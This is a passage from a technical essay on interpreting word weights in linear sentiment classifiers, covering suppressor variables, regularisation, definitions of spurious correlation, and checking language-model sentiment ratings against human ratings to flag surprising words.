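Subtracting this estimate from X₁ leaves the label plus noise with a variance of s₁²(1 − c²) = 0.29 instead of 0.8. A classifier that uses X₁ alone is right about 87% of the time, compared with about 97% for one that uses X₁ − 1.01X₂.

No other classifier does better on these data. For two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the two means. The means differ only in X₁, which makes the weights proportional to 1 and −c(s₁/s₂). Haufe and colleagues scale them so that their squares add up to one:

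w₁ = α, w₂ = −αc(s₁/s₂), with α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²)

This gives 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂. With enough data, an unregularised logistic regression would learn about 6.9 and −7.0, which have the same ratio. X₂ gets a weight slightly larger in magnitude, even though it is independent of the label.

If the two features were independent, the same pair of weights would mean that X₂ was real evidence for the negative label. Haufe and colleagues stress that a user cannot distinguish these cases by the weights alone and needs to know how the features are related in the data.

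Something similar could happen with words. Suppose that half of horror film reviews are positive, as are half of other film reviews, and that "disturbing" is more common in negative reviews in both groups. Horror reviews use "disturbing" much more often than other reviews, whatever the verdict. A classifier can then improve its predictions by giving "horror" a positive weight, which partly offsets the negative weight of "disturbing". A user who saw the positive weight might wrongly conclude that reviewers prefer horror films.

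To rule out such conclusions, Haufe and colleagues propose a requirement called the statistical association property. A method for scoring features has this property if it gives a feature a score significantly different from zero only when the feature is associated with the label. Raw weights lack this property, as the example proves, and so do many popular explanation methods. The property is a minimum requirement, since an association with the label does not show that the feature causes anything.

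Whether a feature without such an association should count as important depends on what the reader wants to know. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish features that influence the model's output from features that have a statistical relation to the label. A suppressor belongs only to the first group. They argue that only features related to the label should be called important, because people tend to read an explanation as information about the world. But leaving out the suppressor would mislead someone who only wants to know how a classifier reaches its scores.

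Testing a classifier without a feature does not reveal whether that feature is a suppressor. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) calculated the results of two such tests for the same kind of data, one that sets the feature's weight to zero and one that shuffles its values. Both give X₂ some importance whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. Retraining without X₂ also gives it importance, because accuracy falls from 97% to 87%. Qu and colleagues kept a word only if a classifier without it did significantly worse. Their filter therefore shows that the word is useful to the classifier, but not that it has its own link to the label.

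The linear activation pattern, which Haufe introduced with other colleagues in 2014, does reject the suppressor in this example. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the classifier's score. The covariance is zero for X₂, because the score is what remains of X₁ after the classifier has subtracted everything that X₂ could predict. It is negative for "prompt", despite the positive weight, because reviews with the word have an average score of −0.44 and the others an average of 0.01. The pattern thus shows the marginal association, which most users probably have in mind when they look at a list of words. It does not show how adding "prompt" to a particular review would change the classifier's score.

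### Correlated words and penalties

The data also may not determine how to divide weight between words that often occur together. Suppose "problems" and "whatsoever" appeared in exactly the same reviews in the first corpus. Weights of +0.98 and 0 would then give the same predictions as +3.00 and −2.02. Only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions, so either word could end up with a positive or negative weight.

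Few words always appear together, but words that often do can still have unstable weights. Kennedy's example is a regression of coffee sales on the prices of coffee and tea. The two prices move together over time, so the estimates vary widely from sample to sample, and the weight on the price of coffee can be positive by chance. Weights are also unstable when the sample is small or a feature hardly varies, as with a rare word, whose value is zero in nearly every review.

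The pair classifier's weight of −1.44 on "problems" depends heavily on the 40 reviews that contain the word without a negator. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.2 to −0.7, so the negative sign is fairly certain. With a tenth of the data and the same proportions, only four such reviews would remain, and the interval would run from −3.7 to +0.9. Qu and colleagues had 200,000 reviews per category, which should make the signs of their weights more reliable, especially for common words.

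Kennedy's remedy for unstable weights is to add information, for instance by using the ratio of the two prices as a single feature. Regularisation similarly adds a general assumption that large weights are unlikely. The common L2 version adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the error that training minimises. This resolves the instability for "problems" and "whatsoever" by giving both words the same weight, a little under 0.49 if the penalty is small.

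A penalty can also change the sign of a weight. These are the weights of the pair classifier for three values of λ:

| λ | "problems" | Negator | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.44 | −1.17 | +4.47 |
| 1 | −0.89 | −1.12 | +3.54 |
| 10 | +0.16 | −0.92 | +1.56 |

As λ grows, the penalty shrinks the large weight on the pair, and the weight on "problems" rises to help fit the reviews that contain both words. With a very strong penalty, each weight becomes proportional to the number of positive reviews with the feature minus the number of negative ones, which for "problems" is 100 − 40. Regularisation therefore moves weights away from conditional associations and towards marginal ones. At λ = 10, the sign of the weight on "problems" matches the word's label distribution again, but the classifier now gives reviews with "problems" and no negator a 60% chance of being positive, when only 25% of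 them are.

Another common penalty, L1, uses the absolute sizes of the weights and sets many to exactly zero. The shorter list of words is easier to check, but Haufe and colleagues warn that it can still include suppressors, because removing a suppressor would make predictions worse.

Qu and colleagues do not mention whether they used a penalty. By default, scikit-learn's logistic regression applies an L2 penalty with λ = 1. With 200,000 reviews, this penalty would barely change the weight of a common word like "problems", but it could shrink the weight of a word that occurs in only a hundred reviews to a fraction of its unpenalised size.

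## Telling a valid surprise from a spurious correlation

The positive weight on "problems" may look like a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that the classifier should not rely on, but researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, for example because it arose by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. But very few of the 65 papers reviewed in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) use a formal causal definition. The review identifies four practical standards that researchers apply instead: whether the correlation is relevant to the task, whether it holds on new data, whether a person would use it for the same task, and whether using it does harm.

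In one of their examples, a model learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The model fails all four standards because the token has nothing to do with the lungs, its position varies between hospitals, no doctor would use it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient.

"Problems" is a harder case. The word is relevant to whether a product works, its weight holds on new Amazon reviews, and it doesn't seem to harm anyone. Under the remaining standard, the result depends on whether a person sees the word alone and calls it negative, or reads "no problems" and counts it as praise. This is the only one of the four standards under which a feature could be suspect merely because it surprises people.

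### A definition that covers every word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that if a task requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Competent speakers know that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so they would not judge a review by that word alone. The paper defines a "competency problem" as one in which no single feature carries any information about the label, so with two labels, exactly half of the texts containing any given word are positive.

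"Competency Problems" (Gardner et al., 2021) attributes departures from an even split of labels among examples containing a given word to bias in how people produce the data. In the paper's model, a person draws examples from a balanced source and discards each negative example containing the word with probability r. The share of positive examples among those with the word then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r).

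To find such words, they use a standard test statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of examples with the word, p̂ is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. In the first invented corpus of the previous section, "problems" appears in 140 reviews, of which 100 are positive, so p̂ is 0.714. With p₀ at 0.5, z is 0.214/0.042, or about 5.1. If the true share were one half, a result this high would occur about twice in ten million samples.

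Testing thousands of words will produce some high values by chance, so Gardner and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, dividing their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words in the vocabulary. For the 28,000 words in one of their datasets, z has to exceed about 4.96. "Problems" would still pass this threshold. Under their model, r would be 0.6, as if someone had discarded 60% of the complaints that mention problems. A simpler explanation for real reviews is that satisfied buyers often write "no problems". In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) similarly objects that the model attributes imbalances to biased annotators when ordinary language use also produces them.

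The statistic grows with the square root of n, so a word found in 10,000 reviews would exceed the same threshold if only 52.5% of them were positive. In a collection of 200,000 reviews, the test would flag many common words, and "great" and "terrible" would get far more extreme values than "problems". A high z shows that an imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance, but this must also be true of any useful feature, so it doesn't separate the words a user should worry about from the rest.

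Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps a system meant only to classify film reviews accurately. They object to the word when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. The Amazon classifiers are meant only to classify reviews accurately. By the strict definition, "problems" is spurious, but so is every other useful word in the model, and being spurious in this sense is no reason to think that the word's weight has the wrong sign.

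The same argument extends to phrases, as Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) show with four training examples in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data meet the strict requirement. But a program can still memorise the pairs, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs as well, then triples, and once every combination is balanced, the program can learn nothing from the data.

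Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that balance is desirable, because readers often lack context and need default assumptions. For example, readers can assume that people are happy to receive a gift, even though some gifts disappoint. The weight on "problems" is also a kind of default, since it is the best guess a program can make without information about word order.

### Informative words and words that matter

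Eisenstein makes a distinction that the strict definition does not. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive sentiment if the reviewers like pizza. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses the sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not change it.

Eisenstein constructs an artificial language in which reviewers write about pizza or sushi. Praise of pizza and criticism of sushi each have a probability of (1 + α)/4, while criticism of pizza and praise of sushi each have a probability of (1 − α)/4. The share of pizza sentences that are positive is then (1 + α)/2, or 80% if α is 0.6. The word "pizza" is therefore informative about the label, but changing it never changes the label, a property he calls counterfactual invariance.

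The reverse can happen too. Suppose that each sentence also has a verb, either plain ("was") or negated ("wasn't"), and an adjective. A positive sentence combines a plain verb with a positive adjective with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb with a negative adjective. A negative sentence combines a plain verb with a negative adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb with a positive adjective. The verb carries no information about the label if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective carries none if β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold when the two probabilities are 1/2:

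| Sentence | Label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| was delicious | positive | 25% |
| wasn't disappointing | positive | 25% |
| was disappointing | negative | 25% |
| wasn't delicious | negative | 25% |

The shares assume that half of the sentences are positive. A z-test on this data would find no association between "delicious" and the label, because the word is as common in complaints as in praise. Yet replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" flips the label every time.

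Eisenstein thinks the correlations worth removing are those like "pizza", where the word helps predict the label but changing it would not change the sentiment. These correlations are unlikely to last, because another group of reviewers may prefer sushi, whereas "amazing" is very unlikely to become an insult. Counts alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of correlation, so someone has to supply knowledge about the task, for instance that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on which actors it names.

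Unlike changing "pizza", changing "problems" often does change the label, as when "no problems" becomes "no benefits". But the sign of the word's weight depends on how often reviewers negate it, which can vary. In the invented corpus, 100 of the 140 reviews with "problems" also contain a negator, and 90% of those are positive, compared with 25% of the other 40. If another shop had 40 such reviews with a negator and 100 without, and the two percentages stayed the same, only 61 of the 140 reviews, or 44%, would be positive. "Problems" would then be a weak sign of a complaint, even though no word or phrase had changed its meaning.

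### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two questions about a word: whether the label depends on it, and whether the word is enough to produce the label. They measure each with a probability. For a word x and a label y:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with the word x and the label y would lose that label if another word that fits the context replaced x.
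- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text without x and with a different label would get the label y if x were put into it.

A word's probability of necessity and probability of sufficiency are both averages over the contexts in which it could appear. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. By this definition, nearly every word is spurious to some degree, since context can modify almost anything, so they suggest treating a feature as non-spurious in practice if its sufficiency is high. They divide spurious features into irrelevant ones, with low necessity, and necessary ones, with high necessity.

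| Word and label | Necessity | Sufficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg", positive | low | low | Joshi and colleagues |
| "not", negative | high | low | Joshi and colleagues |
| "amazing", positive | medium | medium | inferred from the definitions |
| "problems", positive | medium | close to zero | inferred from the definitions |

The word "Spielberg" is irrelevant to a review's sentiment, because a film by another director can be just as brilliant. Removing "not" from "not good" reverses the judgement, but adding "not" somewhere in a favourable review doesn't necessarily make it unfavourable.

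The other two placements depend on the length of the text. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes the label of a one-line review, but probably not that of a long review full of praise. Adding "amazing" can turn "the pizza was greasy" into praise, but the word has no such effect in "amazing how fast it broke". Replacing "problems" in "no problems" with "use" flips the label, while replacing it with "issues" does not. Adding "problems" to a complaint almost never turns it into praise, so the word's sufficiency is near zero.

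"Problems" is about as spurious as "Spielberg" by the paper's measure. But it is closer to "not" in necessity, because it is part of a phrase that decides the label. An ideal reader would ignore "Spielberg" and pay attention to both "not" and "problems".

Joshi and colleagues also estimated necessity in natural language inference, a task in which a program decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They had a language model replace words in a sample of 20 examples and labelled the results themselves. The estimate was 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. The sample is tiny, but a further experiment shows why the difference matters. Erasing information about word overlap from a neural classifier's internal representation sharply reduced its accuracy on the examples where overlap was misleading,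 while erasing information about exclamation marks that they had planted in the data had little effect.

### Sorting words with matched sentences

Estimating these probabilities requires people to relabel edited texts. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, looked for a less laborious way to identify the suspect words in a classifier. They call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. In their classifier for film reviews, the correlations for "masterpiece" and "failure" are genuine, while those for "Spielberg" and "Seagal" (an actor in martial-arts films) are spurious. The weight on "Seagal" was larger in magnitude than the weight on "failure".

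The method starts with the words that have the largest weights. For each sentence containing one of them, a program looks for the sentence with the most similar context around a different word. It compares up to five words on either side using BERT, a neural language model that turns text into lists of numbers. In one match from the film reviews, the program pairs a positive sentence that calls a certain kind of movie "refreshing" to see with a negative one that calls it "rare". In another, it pairs two positive remarks, one about Spielberg's direction and one about the direction of someone called Kevin.

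If positive labels count as +1 and negative ones as −1, the average difference between the labels estimates the word's effect, which statisticians call a treatment effect:

τ = (1/N) Σ (yₛ − yₛ*)

The sum runs over the N sentences s that contain the word, and s* is the closest match for s. The "refreshing" pair contributes 2 and the "Spielberg" pair contributes 0. A value near zero suggests that the word makes no difference in its context.

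Small datasets often contain no close match, which makes the estimate unreliable. Wang and Culotta therefore combined the estimate with other measurements, such as how similar the matches are, the effect among the five closest matches, and the word's original weight. They trained a second logistic regression to predict from these measurements whether a word is spurious. For training, two people labelled 264 words from film reviews, 219 from Kindle book reviews, and others from two sets of online comments used for toxicity classification. The labellers agreed on about 96% of the words.

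The word classifier scored an AUC of 0.78 for film reviews, 0.66 for Kindle reviews, and 0.82 and 0.69 for the two toxicity datasets. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen spurious word gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5. A word classifier trained on Kindle reviews reached 0.74 on film words, which suggests that one set of labelled words can work for several subjects. But at the 0.66 scored for Kindle reviews, the classifier ranks about a third of these pairs wrongly, which is too many to delete words without checking them.

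One of the five words the method considered most suspect in the Kindle reviews was "issues", which human annotators also labelled spurious. Wang and Culotta do not explain this case. Perhaps reviewers mention the issues that a book deals with, which doesn't indicate whether the book is good. In product reviews, the method might wrongly flag "issues" or "problems", because a word can seem to have no effect just because it has a good synonym. The closest match for "I had no problems with it" could easily be "I had no issues with it", which has the same label and so adds zero to the word's estimated effect.

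Wang and Culotta also tried a simpler method, keeping only words from a sentiment lexicon with 2,724 positive and 5,078 negative entries. The resulting classifiers scored about 0.05 to 0.2 lower than those that used the word classifier to choose features. The lexicon lacked words such as "typo", a real complaint about an e-book, and could not distinguish the use of "joke" as praise in "tells funny jokes" from its use as criticism in "this movie is a joke".

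A lexicon would do even less to prevent surprises with the Amazon words. If it listed only words with a clear sentiment, it would remove "minutes" and "zipper". But it would presumably keep "problems" as a negative word, and training would then give that word a positive weight again.

### The cost of removing features

Wang and Culotta divided their test sentences into those where a spurious word misleads the classifier, as "Spielberg" does in a negative sentence, and those where it helps. They then removed words, starting with the most suspect. The sentiment classifier's AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and up to 30 for Kindle reviews on the sentences where the words mislead, but fell by about 20 points for both on the sentences where they help. Overall performance gradually declined because the second group was larger.

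Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, found a similar trade-off without deleting any words. They trained classifiers on two sets of texts in which a cue was more reliable in one set than in the other, and added a penalty for relying on relationships that differ between the sets. In nine experiments with artificially created cues, this method, called invariant risk minimisation, lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points on texts like those used in training. It raised accuracy by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the cue indicated the wrong label.

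They also tested a modern version of the "Spielberg" problem. They added the name Morgan Freeman mostly to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly to negative ones, then compared ordinary training with training under a strong penalty:

| Test reviews | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
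| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

On reviews with an added name, the penalty lowers accuracy by 14.4 points when the name agrees with the label and raises it by 9.7 points when it does not. It therefore improves accuracy on these reviews only if the name is misleading in more than about 60% of them, so the correlation has to reverse rather than just weaken. A penalty one tenth as strong was a better compromise because it somewhat reduced the harm from misleading names and raised accuracy on the combined test set from 73.9% to 74.5%.

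*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves for linear regression that removing a feature can reduce accuracy even if the feature adds no information to the others. In the simplest case, the correct answer is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training selects the set with the smallest sum of squares.

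Without s, the program learns a weight of 2 for z₁ and 0 for z₂. With s, it learns a weight of 1 for both z₁ and s, which gives z₂ an effective weight of α because s contains αz₂. The true weight of z₂ is 2, so keeping the spurious feature s brings the program closer to that weight when α is between 0 and 4. Removing s helps only when α is outside that range.

The proof covers cases with more features than training examples. The Amazon classifiers were each trained on 200,000 reviews, so they are less exposed to this problem than a classifier that a small shop trains on a few hundred. Khani and Liang also found that removing one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. When they removed hair colour, a classifier trained to detect lipstick in celebrity photographs became more sensitive to earrings.

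### Surprise and spuriousness are separate

A word's link to a label can be surprising or expected, and valid or spurious, in any combination. In the table, a link counts as valid if the word helps to express the reviewer's opinion, alone or as part of a phrase.

| | Valid | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprising** | "problems" in positive product reviews | "Russian" in film reviews |
| **Unsurprising** | "refreshing" in positive film reviews | "love" in positive film reviews, for the most part |

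Wang and Culotta's method correctly identified "Russian", among other words, as spurious. Readers have no reason to expect the word to signal praise or criticism, and changing the nationality in a review would not change the review's sentiment.

Users are most likely to miss a largely spurious correlation when it looks natural, as the positive weight on "love" does. Frees and Pollack (2025) report in *CausalSent* that film reviews containing the word have an 18.4% higher chance of being positive. When they used neural networks to account for the other words in each review, the estimated effect of "love" itself was only 2.9%. Many reviews use the word to describe the plot, as in one negative review that mentions "the girl he loves" and then calls him an awful actor. The exact estimate is uncertain because it assumes that the other words capture everything else that matters.

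Looking for surprising words is therefore a poor way to find spurious ones, because it would flag "problems" and "Russian" but miss "love". A surprising weight is worth explaining, but changing the classifier requires evidence beyond the surprise itself.

### When to keep, replace or remove a word

A surprising word should usually stay in the classifier if the classifier will label reviews like those it learned from, accuracy falls without the word, and the training reviews show why the word predicts the label. "Problems" meets these conditions in the Amazon data. Qu and colleagues applied the accuracy condition when they chose words for their user study. That condition is sensible for this use, but it does not rule out suppressor variables. It also does not show whether the word would help with reviews from other shops or later years, so the developer needs new test reviews for those.

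Replacing the word with phrases makes more sense if the word's sign depends on the words around it and the frequency of those surrounding words may change. In the invented corpus, the two classifiers with a single weight for "problems" label all 140 reviews that contain the word as positive and are right about 100 of them. The classifier with an extra feature for "problems" together with a negator is right about 120. The extra feature helps more in the other shop's reviews, where most mentions of problems have no negator. There, the single-weight classifiers each get 61 reviews right, and the classifier with the extra feature gets 111.

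The phrases that Qu and colleagues extracted, such as "no more problems" and "problems since", are natural candidates for features. To use them, the program must keep "no" and "since" instead of deleting them as stop words. Phrases can also mislead, as in "no problems until the motor burned out", but less often than the single word "problems".

Removal suits words like "Spielberg", where changing the word would not change the correct label and one bad film by the director could reverse the link. A correlation in the data does not prove that the classifier relies on the word, so this is worth checking first. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, found no such reliance in their sentiment test. In a logistic regression, the word's weight shows this directly.

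Possible harm can justify removing a word even if accuracy falls. For example, Khani and Liang mention classifiers for toxic comments that score "I'm gay" and "I'm straight" differently. A developer may remove these words to stop a classifier from treating a group's name as evidence of abuse. The developer should then measure accuracy separately for comments that mention each group, because a large drop for one group may barely change the average.

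## Detecting the words that will surprise people

The five Amazon classifiers have 400 top words each, or 2,000 in all, and most of these words probably surprise nobody. To find the ones that do, Qu and colleagues compared the sign of each word's weight with the sentiment a person would expect. That expected sentiment has to come from people or from something that predicts their answers.

### The flagging rule

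For this, the researchers used BART, a language model that dates from 2019 and can estimate how likely it is that one text follows from another. That makes it usable as a zero-shot classifier, a program that assigns labels from their descriptions without training examples for the task. The researchers' prompt was "In Amazon reviews of [CATEGORY] products, word w is y", where y is "positive" or "negative". BART produces a score for each label, a for positive and b for negative, and the software library that they used turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to one. Its default formula is

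P(positive) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The result depends only on the difference between a and b. "Zipper" may fit neither label well, but if its two low scores differ by 2.2, the formula still gives 0.90. A high value therefore means that "positive" fits the word better than "negative" does, but it does not necessarily mean that the word sounds positive.

The rule then combines this probability with the word's place in the classifier's ranking:

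| | P(positive) below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 most positive weights | paradoxical | unclear | expected |
| 200 most negative weights | expected | unclear | paradoxical |

In the following examples, the signs of the weights are real and the probabilities are invented:

| Word | Weight | P(positive) | Surprise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| problems | positive | 0.05 | 0.95 | paradoxical |
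| fit (car products) | negative | 0.90 | 0.90 | paradoxical |
| minutes (pet products) | negative | 0.45 | 0.45 | unclear |
| great | positive | 0.99 | 0.01 | expected |

The "surprise" column expresses the rule as a single number, the probability of the label that the weight does not favour. This is 1 − P(positive) for a word with a positive weight and P(positive) for a word with a negative weight.

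A developer could also sort the words by this number and start at the top, which makes the exact cut-offs less important. The cut-offs are a convention, and the unclear band is wide enough to include a word with a positive weight and a probability of 0.75, whose sentiment most readers would probably guess correctly. Qu and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,000 words were in each group, or whether other cut-offs would have worked as well.

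### What the ratings of 600 words show

To check BART's estimates, the researchers asked people. They chose 120 words per product category by stratified sampling, taking words from every part of the range of BART's scores. Each of 300 participants judged ten words, so that every word had five judges. All were English speakers from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada who had experience of shopping and writing reviews online. They had to go by intuition and choose "positive", "negative" or "not sure". An answer of "not sure" counted as half a positive one:

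human score = (number of "positive" + 0.5 × number of "not sure") / 5

A word with three votes for positive, one for negative and one "not sure" scores 0.7. Across the 600 words, the correlation between the human scores and BART's probabilities was 0.91.

This is a strong result, and BART cannot have memorised the answers, because the researchers collected them years after its training. Many published word ratings are on the internet, so a model may reproduce them without being able to rate other words. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, therefore recommend using new ratings.

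Their guide also gives a way to judge the correlation of 0.91. Averages over a few people vary by chance, which limits how well anything can predict them. If the reliability of the averages is R (roughly, their correlation with the averages of another five people), the highest correlation to expect is √R. A correlation of 0.91 therefore implies a reliability of at least 0.83, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between any two judges' answers. For word ratings in general, Conde and colleagues expect a correlation between individuals of at least 0.2. If it were 0.2, the highest correlation to expect with the averages of five judges would be only 0.75. The participants must have agreed unusually well, and BART's estimates were close to their average.

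The sampling accounts for part of this agreement. A sample from the whole range contains many easy words, on which both BART and the judges will be right. The correlation r follows from the variance V of BART's scores and the variance E of the scatter around the trend:

r² = V / (V + E)

Here V is in units of the human score. If the 600 scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scatter were the same everywhere, the correlation would be about 0.80 among the words between 0.2 and 0.8 and about 0.41 among those below 0.2. These figures are only rough, because the scatter is probably smaller at the ends, where judges tend to agree. They still show that the correlation of 0.91 describes the whole range and is a much weaker guide to the order of words within one group.

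A correlation does not show how many of a detector's flags are right, which matters more. Suppose that 10 of the 200 most positive words sound negative to people, and that the rule flags 9 of them along with 8 of the other 190. It has sorted 191 of the 200 words correctly, but 8 of its 17 flags are wrong.

In the second part of the study, people who saw no explanation judged the sentiment of flagged words correctly half the time. This is the closest thing to a test of the flags. If every flagged word had suggested the opposite sentiment to its weight, people should have done much worse. But the researchers deliberately mixed paradoxical words with unclear ones and do not report separate results for the two groups.

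### Readers who disagree

A word can have an average human score of 0.5 because all five judges were unsure, or because two said "positive", two said "negative" and one was unsure. If all five were unsure, they would all need an explanation whichever sign the weight had, but if they were split, two would expect the weight and two would think it backwards.

Five judges can also miss a large minority opinion. If 30% of readers think a word sounds negative and the rest think it sounds positive, all five judges will answer "positive" about one time in six, making the word look as uncontroversial as "great".

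Qu and colleagues suggest that a language model could serve as a "surrogate average user", but a detector built on average opinion would make mistakes for users whose expectations differ from the average. It would give an unnecessary explanation to a mechanic who already expects "fit" to signal a complaint. Worse, it would give no explanation to a reader who is puzzled by an association that most people find natural.

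There is little evidence that describing the reader in the prompt would solve this. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested whether four language models could predict individual people's survey answers. On the General Social Survey, an American poll, looking up the typical answer for a person's demographic group was right 58.9% of the time, and none of the models did better. On the World Values Survey, all four did considerably worse than the lookup. Opinions on social questions probably vary more than reactions to single words, so the result may not fully carry over. Conde and colleagues consider it an open question whether language models can capture individual differences in word ratings.

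Running a model many times does not show how much people disagree. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) ran each of five models twenty times with some randomness, treating each run as a participant. The ratings varied less between runs than between people. A developer who used the variation between runs to estimate human disagreement would therefore underestimate how many readers a word surprises.

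### Do newer models do better?

BART is old and small by current standards, but its age does not seem to be the method's main weakness. Ogg and colleagues compared ratings from GPT-4o, a much larger model, with human ratings of the words in ANEW, a standard list from 1999. The correlation for valence (how positive or negative a word is) was 0.90. The words and scales differ from those used to test BART, so this does not show that BART is more accurate, only that both models predict average opinion well. ANEW has been public for decades, so GPT-4o may have memorised it, but Conde and colleagues cite a similar result for new ratings. About twenty people rated 100 words for valence, and the correlation with a language model's estimates was above 0.9.

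A more capable model does not always predict ratings better. Conde and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 gave them worse estimates than the older and cheaper GPT-4o. They advise checking every new model against human data, even if an earlier version worked well.

Valence is also among the easier properties to predict. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten openly available models rate more than 100,000 words on fourteen properties, including concreteness and association with taste. Each model's average correlation with human ratings across the fourteen properties was between 0.48 and 0.67. Differences in how particular models judged particular words accounted for only 4.8% of the variation in valence ratings, the lowest share of the fourteen, compared with 34% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. The choice of model should therefore matter less for sentiment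 than for most other judgements, although models that agree can still make the same error.

Two details of that study could improve a detector. For each model, the average of five answers sampled with some randomness matched people's ratings better than a single answer sampled without randomness. The researchers also asked for separate ratings of positivity and negativity, each from 0 to 3. This way, "zipper" can score zero on both scales, while a word that some reviewers use as praise and others as criticism can score high on both. BART's forced choice between two labels might give these two words the same probability.

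The fixed cut-offs are a bigger risk with newer models. Combs, Dametto and colleagues (2025), in *Affective connotations according to LLMs*, found that ratings by GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 correlate strongly with people's but tend to be too extreme. Correlation does not measure this, because stretching all the ratings away from the middle by the same factor leaves it unchanged, but the stretching does change how many words are flagged. For example, if a model doubles the log-odds of every word, a positively weighted word that people would give a probability of 0.30 gets 0.16 from the model, and the rule labels it paradoxical instead of unclear.

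The size of the middle, "unclear" group may also depend on the model. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared four models with human annotators who had sorted texts into 28 emotion categories. GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B chose "neutral" less often than the annotators, by 12 and 14 percentage points, while Qwen3-8B chose it 16 points more often. The study used whole texts, but models could show a similar bias with single words. A developer could correct for this by having people rate a few hundred words from the classifier's lists and setting the cut-offs to match their ratings.

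Performance also depends on the language. Combs and colleagues found that the models tended to do better on English words than on French or German ones, though not for every type of word. For Russian, *Emotional Lexicons* (Iaroshenko and Loukachevitch, 2026) reports that larger models came closer to expert judgements, but that models differed more from people on emotional or sensitive words with strong connotations. A detector of paradoxical weights most needs to get those words right. The correlation of 0.91 comes from English speakers in three countries, so a shop with reviews in another language would need to run its own check.

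### Lexicons and human raters

A sentiment lexicon can replace the language model. The program looks up each top word and flags it if its listed polarity is the opposite of its weight's sign. Lexicons did poorly when Wang and Culotta used one to choose features, but they suit detection better because the goal is to find these mismatches.

A lexicon is free, and anyone can inspect its entries. Its main drawback is that a word may be missing because it is neutral, like "minutes", or because it was overlooked, like "typo", which readers would certainly find negative. A general lexicon also cannot account for the product category, which BART's prompt names.

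Some lexicons give degrees of sentiment. The largest set of human valence ratings that Kriegmair and Wulff discuss is the NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance Lexicon, which covers almost 20,000 English terms. Its 1,020 raters saw four words at a time and picked the most positive and the least positive. A word's score is the share of times raters picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as least positive, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A word picked as most positive 10% of the time and least positive 50% of the time gets −0.4, which converts to 0.30. These scores rank words against one another and are not probabilities, so the cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 would have to change.

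Asking people directly avoids most of these problems. The effort is modest for this task, although Qu and colleagues chose a language model because human assessment takes "significant manual effort". Conde and colleagues estimate that a person can rate about 1,000 words an hour, and they recommend starting with twelve raters. At that rate, twelve raters would need about five hours in total for the 400 top words of one classifier, and 24 hours for all 2,000. The developer would then have the individual answers as well as the average, and could recruit mechanics if the explanations are for mechanics. Online raters may now let a chatbot answer for them, so the developer would need to guard against this. Conde and colleagues suggest checking that no participant's ratings match a popular model's better than they match the other participants'.

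Human ratings become impractical when there are very many items. For example, Qu and colleagues found explanatory phrases by using the same zero-shot classifier to score every candidate phrase around a word.

### Ranking features by interest

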